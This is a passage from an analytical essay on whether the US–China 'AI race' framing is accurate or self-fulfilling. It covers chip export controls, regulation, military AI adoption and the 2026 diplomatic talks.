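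Beijing also fears falling behind, a danger Chinese military writers had warned about for years. Chan reports that American controls on chips and chip-making machines "sent shockwaves through China's Party-state system", and he compares China's resulting effort to make its own chips with the Manhattan Project. Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese suppliers had 41 percent in 2025. The Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls.

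Ó hÉigeartaigh seems right that nobody has shown that China has a state programme to reach superintelligence first. His critics can fairly reply that China is competing hard in chips, robots and military uses of AI, and that American officials can worry about those without believing in a race to AGI. Hass (2026) similarly concludes in *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* that the race framework "flattens and oversimplifies" two different strategies.

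The critics of the AGI story are also less independent of one another than the number of their papers suggests. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind the Transformer article. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote *Against racing to AGI* and, with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The second paper relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh for its account of the rhetoric, and Abiri also cites him. The American advocates of the race formed a similarly small circle, and many of them served on the same commission.

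### A fiction that makes itself true

Even a false story about a race could start one. As Edemilson Paraná does in a *Beijing Review* essay, the American law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson describe a spiral in which each government speeds up because it expects the other to, then treats the other's spending as proof that it was right. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

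*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the Bennett School of Public Policy's collection of Cambridge essays, also argues that the framing's power depends less on its accuracy than on its ability to fulfil itself, according to Computer Weekly.

Arbel and Tokson add that racing may help the rival directly, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. OpenAI explained little about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked when it released the model in September 2024, but competitors could still see from the release that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek published R1 four months later, and such a short lead is a weak reason to give up caution.

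If AI can help to improve AI, even a small lead could grow. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound fast enough for that to happen. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also oppose a race, but they take the possibility more seriously and say that the work of AI coding agents may already be an early stage of this process. If they are right, coming first could matter a great deal, which makes the race more tempting and, in their view, more dangerous.

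The chip controls, which Paraná saw as part of this spiral, are the closest thing to a test of whether the framing is self-fulfilling. The test is imperfect because China had already been building a chip industry for decades, and in 2014 it set out to become a world leader in every major part of the industry by 2030. The controls seem to have sped up this existing effort.

American policy has also contradicted American rhetoric. Trump's officials described AI as a race for global dominance but later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This is hard to explain if the race framing forced each government to escalate. The commercial argument for selling chips was apparently strong enough to influence policy despite the framing, and Nvidia's supporters could even present the sales as a way to win the race.

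### Effects on regulation, safety and diplomacy

Abiri examines the framing's effect on law. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race, and argues that countries that remove their safeguards for fear of each other become less secure. In the near term, he expects weaker rules to help hostile states spread disinformation. Later, weaker rules could put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually lead companies to release AGI that nobody can control.

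These are forecasts about what deregulation would do, so they don't show that race language caused any deregulation. It is well documented that companies and politicians use the race as an argument against rules, but it is harder to establish whether the argument persuades anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024, as the campaign against it had wanted, but he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models instead of the riskiest uses. Trump cancelled Biden's AI safety order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the alarm that followed the release can't have been the reason.

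China fits the theory poorly, because it adopted extensive AI rules while competing with the United States. Abiri could answer that Beijing describes AI as a race less often than Washington does, but the two political systems differ in so many other ways that the comparison would be weak evidence for his theory. An experiment like the one on climate metaphors would test his claim more directly by having people judge the same AI bill with and without talk of a race.

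The clearest evidence on safety comes from the Pentagon. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems and said that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the danger that an AI system does not do what people intend. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned about almost exactly this reasoning in 2018. Hegseth used the race to justify accepting more risk, but his statements do not establish that the military skipped a particular test or that an accident followed.

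Evidence about diplomacy is mixed. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its 2025 AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. This is a believable account of how one country's language can weaken moderates in the other, but it rests on a single remark.

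Race language did not prevent the 2026 talks. That spring, Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". By September he was proposing the incident warnings to Chinese officials.
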